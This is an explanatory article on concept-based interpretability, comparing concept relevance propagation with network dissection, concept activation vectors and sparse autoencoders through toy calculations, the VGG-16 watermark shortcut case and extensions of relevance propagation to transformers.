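# Concept relevance propagation compared with concept activation vectors, network dissection and sparse autoencoder features

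## What is the difference between encoding a concept and using it?

Concept-based interpretability tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in words people already have, such as "fur", "stripes" or "watermark". A network learns its task from examples, and nobody assigns meanings to its internal numbers, so researchers have to work the meanings out afterwards. Network dissection, concept activation vectors, sparse autoencoders and concept relevance propagation are among the best-known methods for doing this. They take their concepts from different sources and score them on different scales, and two of them can give results about the same network that seem to conflict. Much of this apparent conflict arises because encoding a concept is different from using it. A network encodes a concept if its internal numbers contain information about the concept, and uses the concept if that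 information affects the answer.

### Layers, activations and directions

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer turns the final list of numbers into a score for each class. The numbers inside the network are its activations, and one position in a layer's list is a neuron. Convolutional layers, which are standard in image models, group their neurons into channels. Each channel applies one small pattern detector at every place in the image, producing a grid of activations that shows where the pattern occurs. A "unit" can be either a single neuron or a whole channel.

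A layer with three units produces three activations for each image, such as (3, 3, 0), which are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional activation space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the geometry is the same. Moving in the direction (1, 0, 0) raises only the first activation, and moving in the direction (1, 1, 0) raises the first two equally. A concept may correspond to a direction that combines several units rather than to a single unit. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis for language models as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces of the network's representations (single directions, in the simplest case).

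The gradient of an output lists its derivative with respect to each activation, which is the rate at which the output changes when that activation rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the gradient by any other direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the rate of change in that direction.

### Encoding

A layer encodes a concept if someone can read the concept off its activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a classifier trained on the activations to predict some property of the input. How much a layer encodes therefore depends partly on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

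Take a layer with three units: h1 responds to fur, h2 to grass and h3 to printed text. The network computes its score for the class "animal" as

f = 2·ReLU(h1 − h3),

where ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Fur raises the score and text lowers it, as might happen if most of the training images with text on them were posters and packaging. Six images will do:

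| Image | Content | (h1, h2, h3) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fur on grass | (3, 3, 0) | 6 |
| B | fur alone | (3, 0, 0) | 6 |
| C | grass alone | (0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| D | fur on grass, faint text | (3, 3, 1) | 4 |
| E | fur on grass, strong text | (3, 3, 4) | 0 |
| Blank | nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The layer encodes grass perfectly, since the rule "grass is present if h2 is above 1.5" sorts all six images correctly. But h2 does not occur in the formula for f, so its value cannot affect the score of any image. Images A and B differ only in the grass, and both score 6. C and the blank image also differ only in the grass, and both score 0. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar toy network for adding numbers, in which sums can be read perfectly from units whose output weight is zero.

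Here grass has its own unit, but real cases can be less tidy. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, sketch a case in which the same two features distinguish both colours and shapes, with different weights for each task. Suppose the colour score depends on x1 + x2 and the shape score on x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 are the two features. One can then read the shape from the features that the colour classifier uses, yet a change of shape that leaves x1 + x2 the same doesn't affect the colour score. The colour classifier uses both units without using the shape information in them, so knowing which units matter isn't always enough to tell which concepts a model uses.

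### Three senses of use

A network uses a concept if the concept's representation affects the output. There are at least three ways to measure this effect, and they give three different sets of numbers for image D.

Sensitivity is how fast the output changes for a small move along a direction in activation space. On D, h1 − h3 is 2. Because this is positive, ReLU passes it through, so the score near D is 2·h1 − 2·h3 and the gradient is (2, 0, −2). A small increase in fur (h1) therefore raises the score by as much as an equal increase in text (h3) lowers it.

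Contribution is the share of an actual output credited to a unit or direction on a given input. Image D scores 4, which has to be divided among the units. One simple rule multiplies each value by its derivative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) discusses this rule under the name Gradient * Input. Fur gets 3 × 2 = 6, grass gets 0 and text gets 1 × (−2) = −2, which add up to 4. Fur can receive more than the whole score because text has a negative share. Other rules divide the 4 differently.

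The ablation effect is the change in output from removing a unit or direction. Removing a unit usually means setting it to zero, and removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Without fur, D becomes (0, 3, 1), the difference h1 − h3 is −1, and the score falls from 4 to 0. Removing text instead raises the score from 4 to 6.

| Unit on image D | Activation | Sensitivity | Contribution | Ablation effect |
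|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, fur | 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| h2, grass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3, text | 1 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

By all three measures, the network does not use grass. The measures differ in how they rank fur and text, which have sensitivities of equal size and opposite sign, but fur has three times the contribution and twice the ablation effect. Fur's contribution of 6 overstates how much removing it lowers the score, because the score cannot fall below zero.

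The columns are also not on a common scale. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. Its example is the function sin(x1) + cos(x2), which equals 1 at the point (0, 0). The output there is sensitive to x1 and not to x2, yet its entire value comes from x2. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), no formula that gives one number per input can satisfy both a weak version of the local, sensitivity-like requirement and the requirement that the scores add up to the output. The argument starts from the fact that even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, while such a formula gives only D numbers.

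The gaps are wider on other images. On E, strong text has pushed h1 − h3 down to −1, where ReLU is flat, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The score is also 0, which leaves nothing to divide into contributions. Yet removing the text raises the score from 0 to 6, the largest ablation effect that h3 has on any of the six images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) raises this as a general objection to gradients, because the gradient is zero where a function has levelled off, even for the input that brought it there. Conversely, image A contains no text, so h3 contributes nothing and removing it changes nothing, but the sensitivity to text is still −2, as on D.

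Ablation changes the network and observes what follows, but it has problems too. Ancona and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on how many features one removes at a time, and the toy network is an example. On D, removing fur alone changes the score by −4 and removing text alone changes it by +2. These effects sum to −2, but removing both at once takes the score from 4 to 0, a change of −4. The result also depends on what value replaces a removed feature. Zero means "absent" in this layer because the blank image produces zeros, but this isn't guaranteed in a trained network.

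### Where each method gets its concepts

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation. The method starts from the network's own units, which a person names afterwards by looking at example images. It gives each unit a relevance score, which measures the unit's contribution to a chosen output on a given image, and a heatmap showing where in the image that relevance lies.

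Network dissection takes its concepts from images in which people have outlined and named regions such as "head" or "tree". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes its score as the overlap between those regions and the places where a unit is strongly active. The calculation does not use the network's output.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction that a linear probe finds between two groups of user-supplied examples, one with the concept and one without. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along that direction raises the class score, so it summarises the sign of a sensitivity over many images.

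A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from the network's activations, without labels, by reconstructing each set of activations from a few dictionary entries. A feature's activation measures how strongly the feature is present on an input. Measuring how much the network uses the feature requires an additional method. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used gradients and ablations.

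### Auditing a model for a shortcut

The distinction matters when someone audits a model for a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task. Animals in photographs often stand on grass, so an auditor of the toy network might reasonably suspect that it recognises animals by their background. A probe for grass would succeed completely. If the auditor took that as proof that the network relies on grass, the developers would try to remove a dependence that does not exist and overlook the effect of text.

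*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in medical imaging. The researchers trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays, and measured how well a new final layer could predict the patient's age from the networks' internal features. Some networks learned from balanced data, from which the researchers had removed the age difference between patients with and without effusion. Others learned from biased data, in which they had widened it to about 11 years. Among networks with an average age-prediction error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training, so the error did not show which training a network had received.

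A model that strongly encodes an attribute and performs unfairly across it doesn't necessarily use that attribute. In a skin-disease model from the same study, age was easy to predict and performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But when Brown and colleagues trained versions with more or less age information, they found no statistically significant link between the amount of age information and the disparity.

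Encoding is still relevant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared many X-ray models and found that those with more readable demographic information also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that rule out disease, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung. This conflicts less with Brown and colleagues' results than it may seem to. Yang and colleagues varied the training settings on the same data. Brown and colleagues also saw disparity grow with encoding within their own biased dataset, but the relationship did not hold across datasets. A successful probe is a decent reason to look further, but an auditor with only one model can't infer from the probe that the model takes the shortcut.

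To look further, an auditor has to choose a sense of use and the images to measure it on. An auditor who ablates h3 on clean photographs like A will find no effect and may conclude that the network does not depend on text. One who computes gradients on images like E will also find no effect. Use can also be a matter of degree. Achtibat and colleagues traced part of an image classifier's score for the class "safe" to channels that respond to a watermark, then set the 20 most relevant of those channels to zero, one after another. They found that the watermark helped the prediction but was not decisive, because the network also used other evidence to recognise the safe.

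## How does concept relevance propagation score the units inside a network?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) takes its relevance scores from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score that a network gives an image among the network's units. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published LRP in 2015 to work out how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. LRP works backward from the output to the pixels and computes a score for every hidden unit along the way. Achtibat and colleagues observe that researchers mostly disregarded these hidden scores, since a unit's score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the unit responds to. CRP keeps the scores and adds a way to find out what each unit responds to.

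### Dividing a score layer by layer

LRP starts from the numbers of an ordinary run of the network. Take a unit j and the units i in the layer below that feed into it. Unit i has activation a_i, and the connection from i to j has weight w_ij, so i supplies j with the amount

z_ij = a_i·w_ij.

Unit j adds up these amounts to get z_j = Σ_i z_ij and applies its nonlinear function to the total. Researchers call the z values pre-activations because they come before the nonlinear function.

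The backward pass runs in the opposite direction. Suppose unit j has received relevance R_j from the layer above. LRP passes this relevance down in proportion to what each input supplied:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j)·R_j.

An input that supplied half of z_j gets half of R_j, and one that reduced a positive z_j gets a negative share. Most units feed several units in the next layer, so the relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it receives from them, R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j). The process starts at the output, where the relevance is the class score. Relevance passes unchanged through functions like ReLU because they have one input and one output.

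For the toy network from the previous section, it helps to split the formula f = 2·ReLU(h1 − h3) into two steps. A unit m first computes ReLU(h1 − h3), and the output then doubles it. The weights from h1, h2 and h3 into m are 1, 0 and −1. On image D, where the activations are (3, 3, 1), the total arriving at m is 2 and the score is 4. Going backwards, m is the output's only input and gets all 4. LRP then divides this 4 among the three units:

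| Unit on image D | Activation | Weight into m | z_ij | Share of z_j | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, fur | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3/2 | 6 |
| h2, grass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3, text | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Total | | | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The shares add up to 1 because the z_ij add up to z_j. Every unit therefore passes on as much relevance as it received, and the total is the same in every layer. This property, called conservation, ties each unit's relevance to the size of the output. A relevance of 6 on image D therefore means 6 points of the animal score, which the −2 from the text partly offsets.

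These are the same numbers that Gradient * Input gave for image D, and the two methods would agree for any network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs. Suppose R_j equals a_j times the derivative of the score with respect to a_j, as it does at the output, where the derivative is 1. If the ReLU let the total through, a_j equals z_j and the two cancel in the rule. The relevance of unit i is then a_i times the weighted sum of the derivatives for the units above it, which equals a_i times the derivative of the score with respect to a_i. If the ReLU blocked the total, unit j adds nothing to either the relevance or the derivative of unit i.

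Researchers rarely use the basic rule throughout a network. Gradients become noisy in networks with many layers, and LRP has the advantage that the rule can change from layer to layer. The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator so that the shares don't become huge when z_j is close to zero. The added number absorbs a little relevance. With an ε of 2 at unit m, which is unrealistically large but keeps the arithmetic simple, the relevances of 6 and −2 on image D would become 3 and −1, and half of the score would be lost. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive connections. With γ = 1, the weight of fur counts double, the pre-activations become 6 and −1, and the relevances become 4.8 and −0.8, which still add up to 4. Achtibat and colleagues follow earlier recommendations and combine different rules in different parts of the network, so their scores depend partly on that choice.

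### Restricting the backward pass

LRP already makes one selection. Before the backward pass begins, it keeps the score of one class and sets the others to zero, because otherwise the result would mix evidence for dogs with evidence for every other class. CRP makes the same kind of selection inside the network. The user, or a program that ranks units by relevance, draws up a condition set θ listing the units through which relevance may pass. The rule then becomes

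R_(i←j)(x | θ ∪ θ_l) = (z_ij / z_j) · Σ_(c∈θ_l) δ_jc · R_j(x | θ).

Here x is the image, θ_l lists the chosen units in layer l, and θ contains the conditions from the layers above. The symbol δ_jc equals 1 if j and c are the same unit and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 for the listed units and 0 for the rest. In code, the layer's relevance is multiplied by a mask of these ones and zeros before it is propagated further. A layer without conditions passes on all its relevance.

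On image D, conditions on "animal" at the output and h1 in the hidden layer let through only fur's relevance of 6. Conditions within one layer act like a logical OR. If h1 and h3 are both listed, relevance can pass through either, and the total is 6 − 2 = 4. Conditions in different layers act like a logical AND, because relevance must pass through a listed unit in each of those layers. For example, conditions on "dog" and "fur" select the part of the dog score that came through the fur unit. Adding a condition on a "brown" unit in a lower layer would narrow this to the part of fur's contribution that came through brown.

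In a convolutional layer, the mask applies to whole channels. A channel's score for an image is the sum of the relevance at all its positions. Continuing the masked backward pass to the pixels gives the channel's heatmap. The heatmap's values add up to the same score, except for any relevance that ε and the layers' constant terms absorb.

### From one heatmap to many

An ordinary LRP heatmap is the sum of the heatmaps of all the channels in a layer, so it hides much of what each channel contributes. If the faint text on image D lay across the animal's fur, the negative relevance from the text and the positive relevance from the fur would fall on the same pixels and partly cancel. Two masked passes, one for the text and one for the fur, would put them in separate heatmaps.

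Achtibat and colleagues give an example in which a network recognises a dog. The ordinary heatmap is brightest around the eye, although the "fur" channel contributes more to the score than the "eye" channel. The fur channel's relevance is spread over much of the animal, so each pixel gets little, while the eye channel's smaller total falls on a few pixels and makes them brighter.

One can also add up a channel's relevance over part of the image. In a photograph classified as "tabby cat", Achtibat and colleagues selected the flowers at the bottom, where the ordinary heatmap showed a little relevance. Of the relevance in that region, 6.1% came through a channel whose example images showed flowerpots and 5.4% through one whose examples showed pasture, so the network was using vegetation, to a small extent, as evidence for a cat. Repeating the calculation for every region and colouring each by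 its most relevant channel produces a "concept atlas". For a picture of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap pointed mainly to the head. The atlas assigned most of the upper body to two "dots" channels, and dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction.

Relevance messages between two hidden layers show how a higher channel draws on lower ones. For each pair of channels, the method sums the messages R_(i←j) over all positions in both, then ranks the lower channels by their totals. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel they named "animal on branch", using a photograph of a brightly coloured bee-eater. The channel drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Another channel's examples suggested "animal in dry grassland", but in a photograph of a leopard it drew on a "dotted, spotted" channel as well as vegetation channels,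 so it responded partly to the leopard's coat. The resulting graph of channels applies to a single prediction, and the same channel may depend on other things in another image, whereas a graph built from the weights alone would be the same for every image.

The relevance in a real layer is usually spread across many channels. For the photograph of the tabby cat, the most relevant of the layer's 512 channels carried 5.8% of the total, so the top five could together have held at most 29%. A list of five named concepts therefore shows only the largest of many contributions.

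### Choosing example images by relevance

None of this says what a channel stands for. The usual way to find out is activation maximisation, which in its simplest form searches a dataset for the images that activate the channel most strongly. For an image x, it ranks by

Σ_i z_i(x) or max_i z_i(x),

where i runs over the channel's positions. The sum favours patterns that fill the image, such as water, and the maximum favours small ones, such as a bow tie. Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximisation as a complement. It puts relevance in place of activation:

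Σ_i R_i(x | θ) or max_i R_i(x | θ).

The results for the toy network are quite different:

| Image | h1 fur: activation | h1 fur: relevance | h2 grass: activation | h2 grass: relevance | h3 text: activation | h3 text: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

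Activation maximisation finds four equally good examples of fur. Relevance maximisation drops one of them, image E, because text cancels the animal score there and leaves no relevance to assign to fur. For grass, activation maximisation returns four clear examples, from which a person could easily name the unit. Relevance maximisation returns none, because grass didn't contribute to the animal score of any image. A search by relevance for the images where text counts most heavily against "animal" would find D, where text has a relevance of −2, but miss E, where strong text cancels the whole score and leaves no relevance to assign.

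Because relevance depends on the chosen output, one channel can have a separate set of examples for each class. Achtibat and colleagues did this for channel 457 in a layer of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. The three classes that relied on it most were "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Their shared feature, the colour red, was easier to recognise in examples from a single class than in a mixed set. The class doesn't have to be the correct label, so the ranking also works on unlabelled images.

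Whole photographs can still mislead viewers about what a unit responds to. One set of examples included a bird with a red spot on its head, but the channel responded to the stripes on its breast. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the spot distracted them too. They therefore crop each example to the part of the image that can affect the unit. To find this part, they replace the basic rule with one that divides relevance equally among all connected inputs, which shows which pixels have any connection to the unit. They then black out the pixels whose relevance is below a threshold, such as 40% of the heatmap's maximum.

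Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute whose researchers developed CRP, describes two stages of work. The first stage, collecting example images, happens once per model. For VGG-16 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it took 27 minutes on a 2017 graphics card, plus 50 minutes for cropping and masking. The second, scoring the channels for a new image and drawing heatmaps for the most relevant ones, took less than a second.

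### The watermark on the safe

The fullest demonstration of these tools is the watermark case from the previous section. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and one of its classes is "safe". Achtibat and colleagues gave a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet a picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The LRP heatmap showed a horizontal band where the watermark was. They summed the relevance over that band for each channel in features.30, one of the later convolutional layers, and found several highly relevant channels, including channel 361.

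The images that activated channel 361 most strongly contained thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. An auditor who saw only these images would probably call it a line detector and see nothing wrong. The images in which the channel was most relevant mostly contained written characters. The channel responds to fine white strokes in general, so both sets of images fit it, but the second set shows where those strokes contributed most to the network's answers.

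The researchers then tested the finding with the ablation already described, recording the network's confidence in its four leading classes as they zeroed the 20 channels. The channels helped, but the network could recognise the safe without them. Both relevance and ablation indicated that the network used the watermark, but only ablation showed how much the network needed it. The test covered one picture, so it gives little idea of how the network would treat other safes, especially those that are harder to recognise.

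Relevance maximisation can also find the images and classes that a given channel matters for. For channel 361, the classes included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Photographs in these classes carried similar watermarks, often too faint to notice at a glance, and heatmaps restricted to channel 361 highlighted the writing. Examining one picture of a safe had therefore revealed a shortcut that the network used for many classes. But the channel also helped the network recognise the whiskers of a puma and the threads of a spider web. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that deleting it could damage those predictions, and that a correction limited to the affected classes might be better.

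The case began when a person noticed a suspicious heatmap. An alternative is to compute LRP heatmaps for many images and cluster them, in the hope that images with a shortcut form their own group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this approach as a way of labelling images by shortcut. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when images that broke the usual pattern were very rare. Fraunhofer HHI lists two 2023 applications of CRP to the same general problem. One was a search for channels in object-detection and segmentation models that respond to the background instead of the object, and the other combined CRP with methods for correcting the model.

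### Can people read the explanations?

In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use CRP to spot a shortcut. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks and trained one to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw images with the border and explanations of the networks' predictions, and had to say whether the border had affected each prediction. Each kind of explanation was shown to a separate group of 25 participants.

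| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with relevance maximisation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers when the border did affect the prediction, and the true negative rate is the share when it did not. Guessing would give 50% for both. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late convolutional layer, was second best. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a neutral input and the actual image, gave participants almost no useful information. The study also included ordinary LRP, as well as SHAP, which is based on removing parts of the input. Participants were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the other four methods.

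This is good evidence that CRP gave people more information than a single heatmap did. But the study compared CRP only with methods that produce heatmaps, not with network dissection, concept activation vectors or sparse autoencoders. The CRP group also saw example images that the others did not, so the result can't separate the effect of the relevance scores from that of the examples. And the participants knew in advance which shortcut to look for, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

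Even with CRP, people wrongly blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. They also rated CRP's explanations the least clear of the five, and those from LRP and integrated gradients the clearest. The group that saw integrated gradients was the most confident, at about 77%, but performed worst. An auditing team that chose its tools by user preference would have chosen poorly here.

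### What a unit's name depends on

CRP computes its scores without concept labels, but getting from a score to a statement such as "the network used fur" requires two assumptions. One is that a unit stands for a concept. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept for practical reasons, while acknowledging that several channels may encode a concept together. The condition set can list a group of channels, but someone has to know which channels belong in it. In the earlier example with two features that both carried colour and shape, CRP would give each feature its correct share of the colour score, but neither share would be the contribution of colour alone or of shape alone.

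A single channel can also represent several concepts. Channel 350 in features.26 of VGG-16 is polysemantic, responding to both cars and coarse patterns. Its strongest activations came mostly from brightly coloured vehicles, though bananas and artichokes were also among the top classes. The top classes by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". Relevance maximisation narrowed the channel's role to grey vehicles and scaly skin, which are still two concepts. A relevance score for this channel on a new photograph would not show which of the two it had detected, so a person would have to determine that from the heatmap.

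The other assumption is that a person can name the concept correctly from the examples. Achtibat and colleagues describe their own names as subjective and show cases where they could not settle on one. When VGG-16 recognised a koala, four of the five most relevant channels corresponded to its face, and it was unclear whether some of them responded to the fur, the eyes or both. Another network's examples were hard to interpret, partly because its dataset consisted almost entirely of birds, so every channel's examples showed birds. A wrong name does not change the relevance score, but it turns a correct statement about channel 132 into a false one about eyes. CRP itself has no check for this error.

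### Extending the scores to transformers

The basic rule needs a sum to divide, and a convolutional layer provides one. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain other kinds of operations. A transformer represents text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention layers pass information between them. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a number that measures how well they match. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to compute a weighted sum of lists of numbers called values. The feed-forward blocks between attention layers consist of more ordinary layers of neurons.

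Early attempts applied LRP to only part of a transformer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass there. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of a 2022 method by Ali and colleagues applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not the feed-forward blocks.

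Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the whole transformer architecture. The weighted sum in attention multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both are activations, so both should receive relevance. Their rule divides the relevance among the products as usual, in proportion to what each adds to the sum, and then splits each product's share equally between its weight and its value. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two values that are both 4. The products are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. If the result has a relevance of 4, the first weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and value get 0.5 each.

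Softmax is harder, because it has an output even when its inputs are all zero. With N inputs of zero, each output is 1/N, and the inputs can hardly claim credit for it. The AttnLRP rule therefore lets a constant term absorb part of the relevance:

R_i = x_i·(R'_i − s_i·Σ_j R'_j),

where x_i is an input to softmax, s_i is the matching output and R' is the relevance arriving from above. If all the inputs are zero, they receive nothing. For normalisation layers, which divide a token's activations by a measure of their overall size, the same approach would lose nearly all the relevance to the constant term. The researchers treat the divisor as a fixed number instead, and relevance passes through unchanged.

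Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by replacing parts of the input in order of relevance and measuring the gap between the results of starting with the most relevant parts and starting with the least relevant. A larger gap means the relevance scores ranked the parts better. On a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the method of Ali and colleagues, which sends no relevance through softmax, scored 2.53. Most of the improvement came from the γ rule, since the older method reached 6.06 once the researchers added it. The new attention rules made more difference in language models, where neither method used the γ rule. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and the older method 7.85. A method that combines gradients with attention weights scored 9.79, so AttnLRP's lead over the best alternative was fairly small. All these tests replace parts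 of the input, so they check the scores of hidden neurons only indirectly.

For hidden neurons, the 2024 paper gives examples from Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given a sentence about where the ice bear lives, the model predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified neuron 3948 in layer 17 as one of the contributing neurons. The sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its output weights favoured words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". The researchers then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, found with a prompt about sweets, and the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but the result combines two different tests, removing one neuron and amplifying another far beyond its normal range. The example also departs from CRP by using relevance to find the neurons but activation to choose the sentences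 that explain them. The resulting names therefore describe what activates a neuron, which is not necessarily what the model uses it for.

Later work has mostly tried to make LRP easier to apply to new architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of calculations that machine-learning software already records to compute gradients, so the method does not depend on one network design. Outside interpretability research, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's token scores to reduce false statements by models that process text and other inputs, such as images.

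Methods still differ in how they treat softmax. *HiLRP* (2026) reduces many forms of attention to four kinds of operation and gives each a rule that conserves relevance, so any combination of them also conserves it. Its rule for softmax treats the denominator as fixed, much as AttnLRP does for normalisation layers. AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance at softmax, on the grounds that part of the output does not come from the inputs. The two methods can therefore assign different relevance to the same neuron on the same input, even though both scores are called the neuron's contribution.

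## What does network dissection show by matching units to labelled image regions?

In concept relevance propagation, a person has to look at example images and name each unit. Network dissection automates this by naming each unit after the labelled image regions that best match its activity. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for convolutional networks. The labels describe what units encode, and some of the same researchers later removed units to test whether the network uses them.

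### From activation map to label

The method needs images in which people have labelled many concepts in detail. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, and most labels apply to individual pixels. A black pixel on a cat's front leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden contains over 60,000 images, according to Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018).

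The network processes every image, and each channel k produces a grid of activations. For each channel, the method sets a threshold T_k that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The grid is much coarser than the image. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, for example, it has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The method enlarges the grid to the size of the labelled image, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells, and keeps the pixels at or above T_k as the channel's region, M_k.

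The score for a channel k and a concept c is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|,

where L_c is the region that people labelled with the concept. The sums run over all images with labels of the same category, such as materials. Here is an example with three tiny images and the concept "fur", counted in pixels:

| Image | Channel's region | Fur region | Intersection | Union |
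|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 28 | 8 | 36 |

The IoU is 8/36, or about 0.22. The channel misses some of the fur in image 2 and is active in image 3, which contains no fur, and both errors lower the score.

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and label it with the highest-scoring concept. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. But a channel's region covers only about 0.5% of the dataset, so a colour that covered more than 12.5% of all pixels could never have a detector, even if the channel's region lay entirely inside it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

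*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) changed the method slightly by keeping the top 1% of activations and replacing the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the 512 channels matched 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Channel 150 matched "airplane", which was not one of the scene labels, with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a threshold on its peak activation separated aeroplanes from the other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, so a channel can detect an object quite well even if it outlines it poorly.

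People often agreed with network dissection's labels, though less often than with labels written by people. In 2017, Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels.

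### Labels for the toy network

The toy network's images have no pixels, so the calculation treats each image as a single pixel. Six images are too few for a top-0.5% threshold, so this example uses a threshold of 1.5 for all three units. With that threshold, h1 is active on A, B, D and E, h2 on A, C, D and E, and h3 only on E, because the text on D is too faint to bring h3 above the threshold.

| Unit | IoU with fur | IoU with grass | IoU with text | Label | Ablation effect on D |
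|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | fur | −4 |
| h2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | grass | 0 |
| h3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | text | +2 |

All three units get the right label. But the grass unit, which never affects the score, has an IoU of 1, while the text unit, which can cancel the score completely, has an IoU of 0.5. An auditor who ranked the units by IoU would therefore put the grass unit above the text unit.

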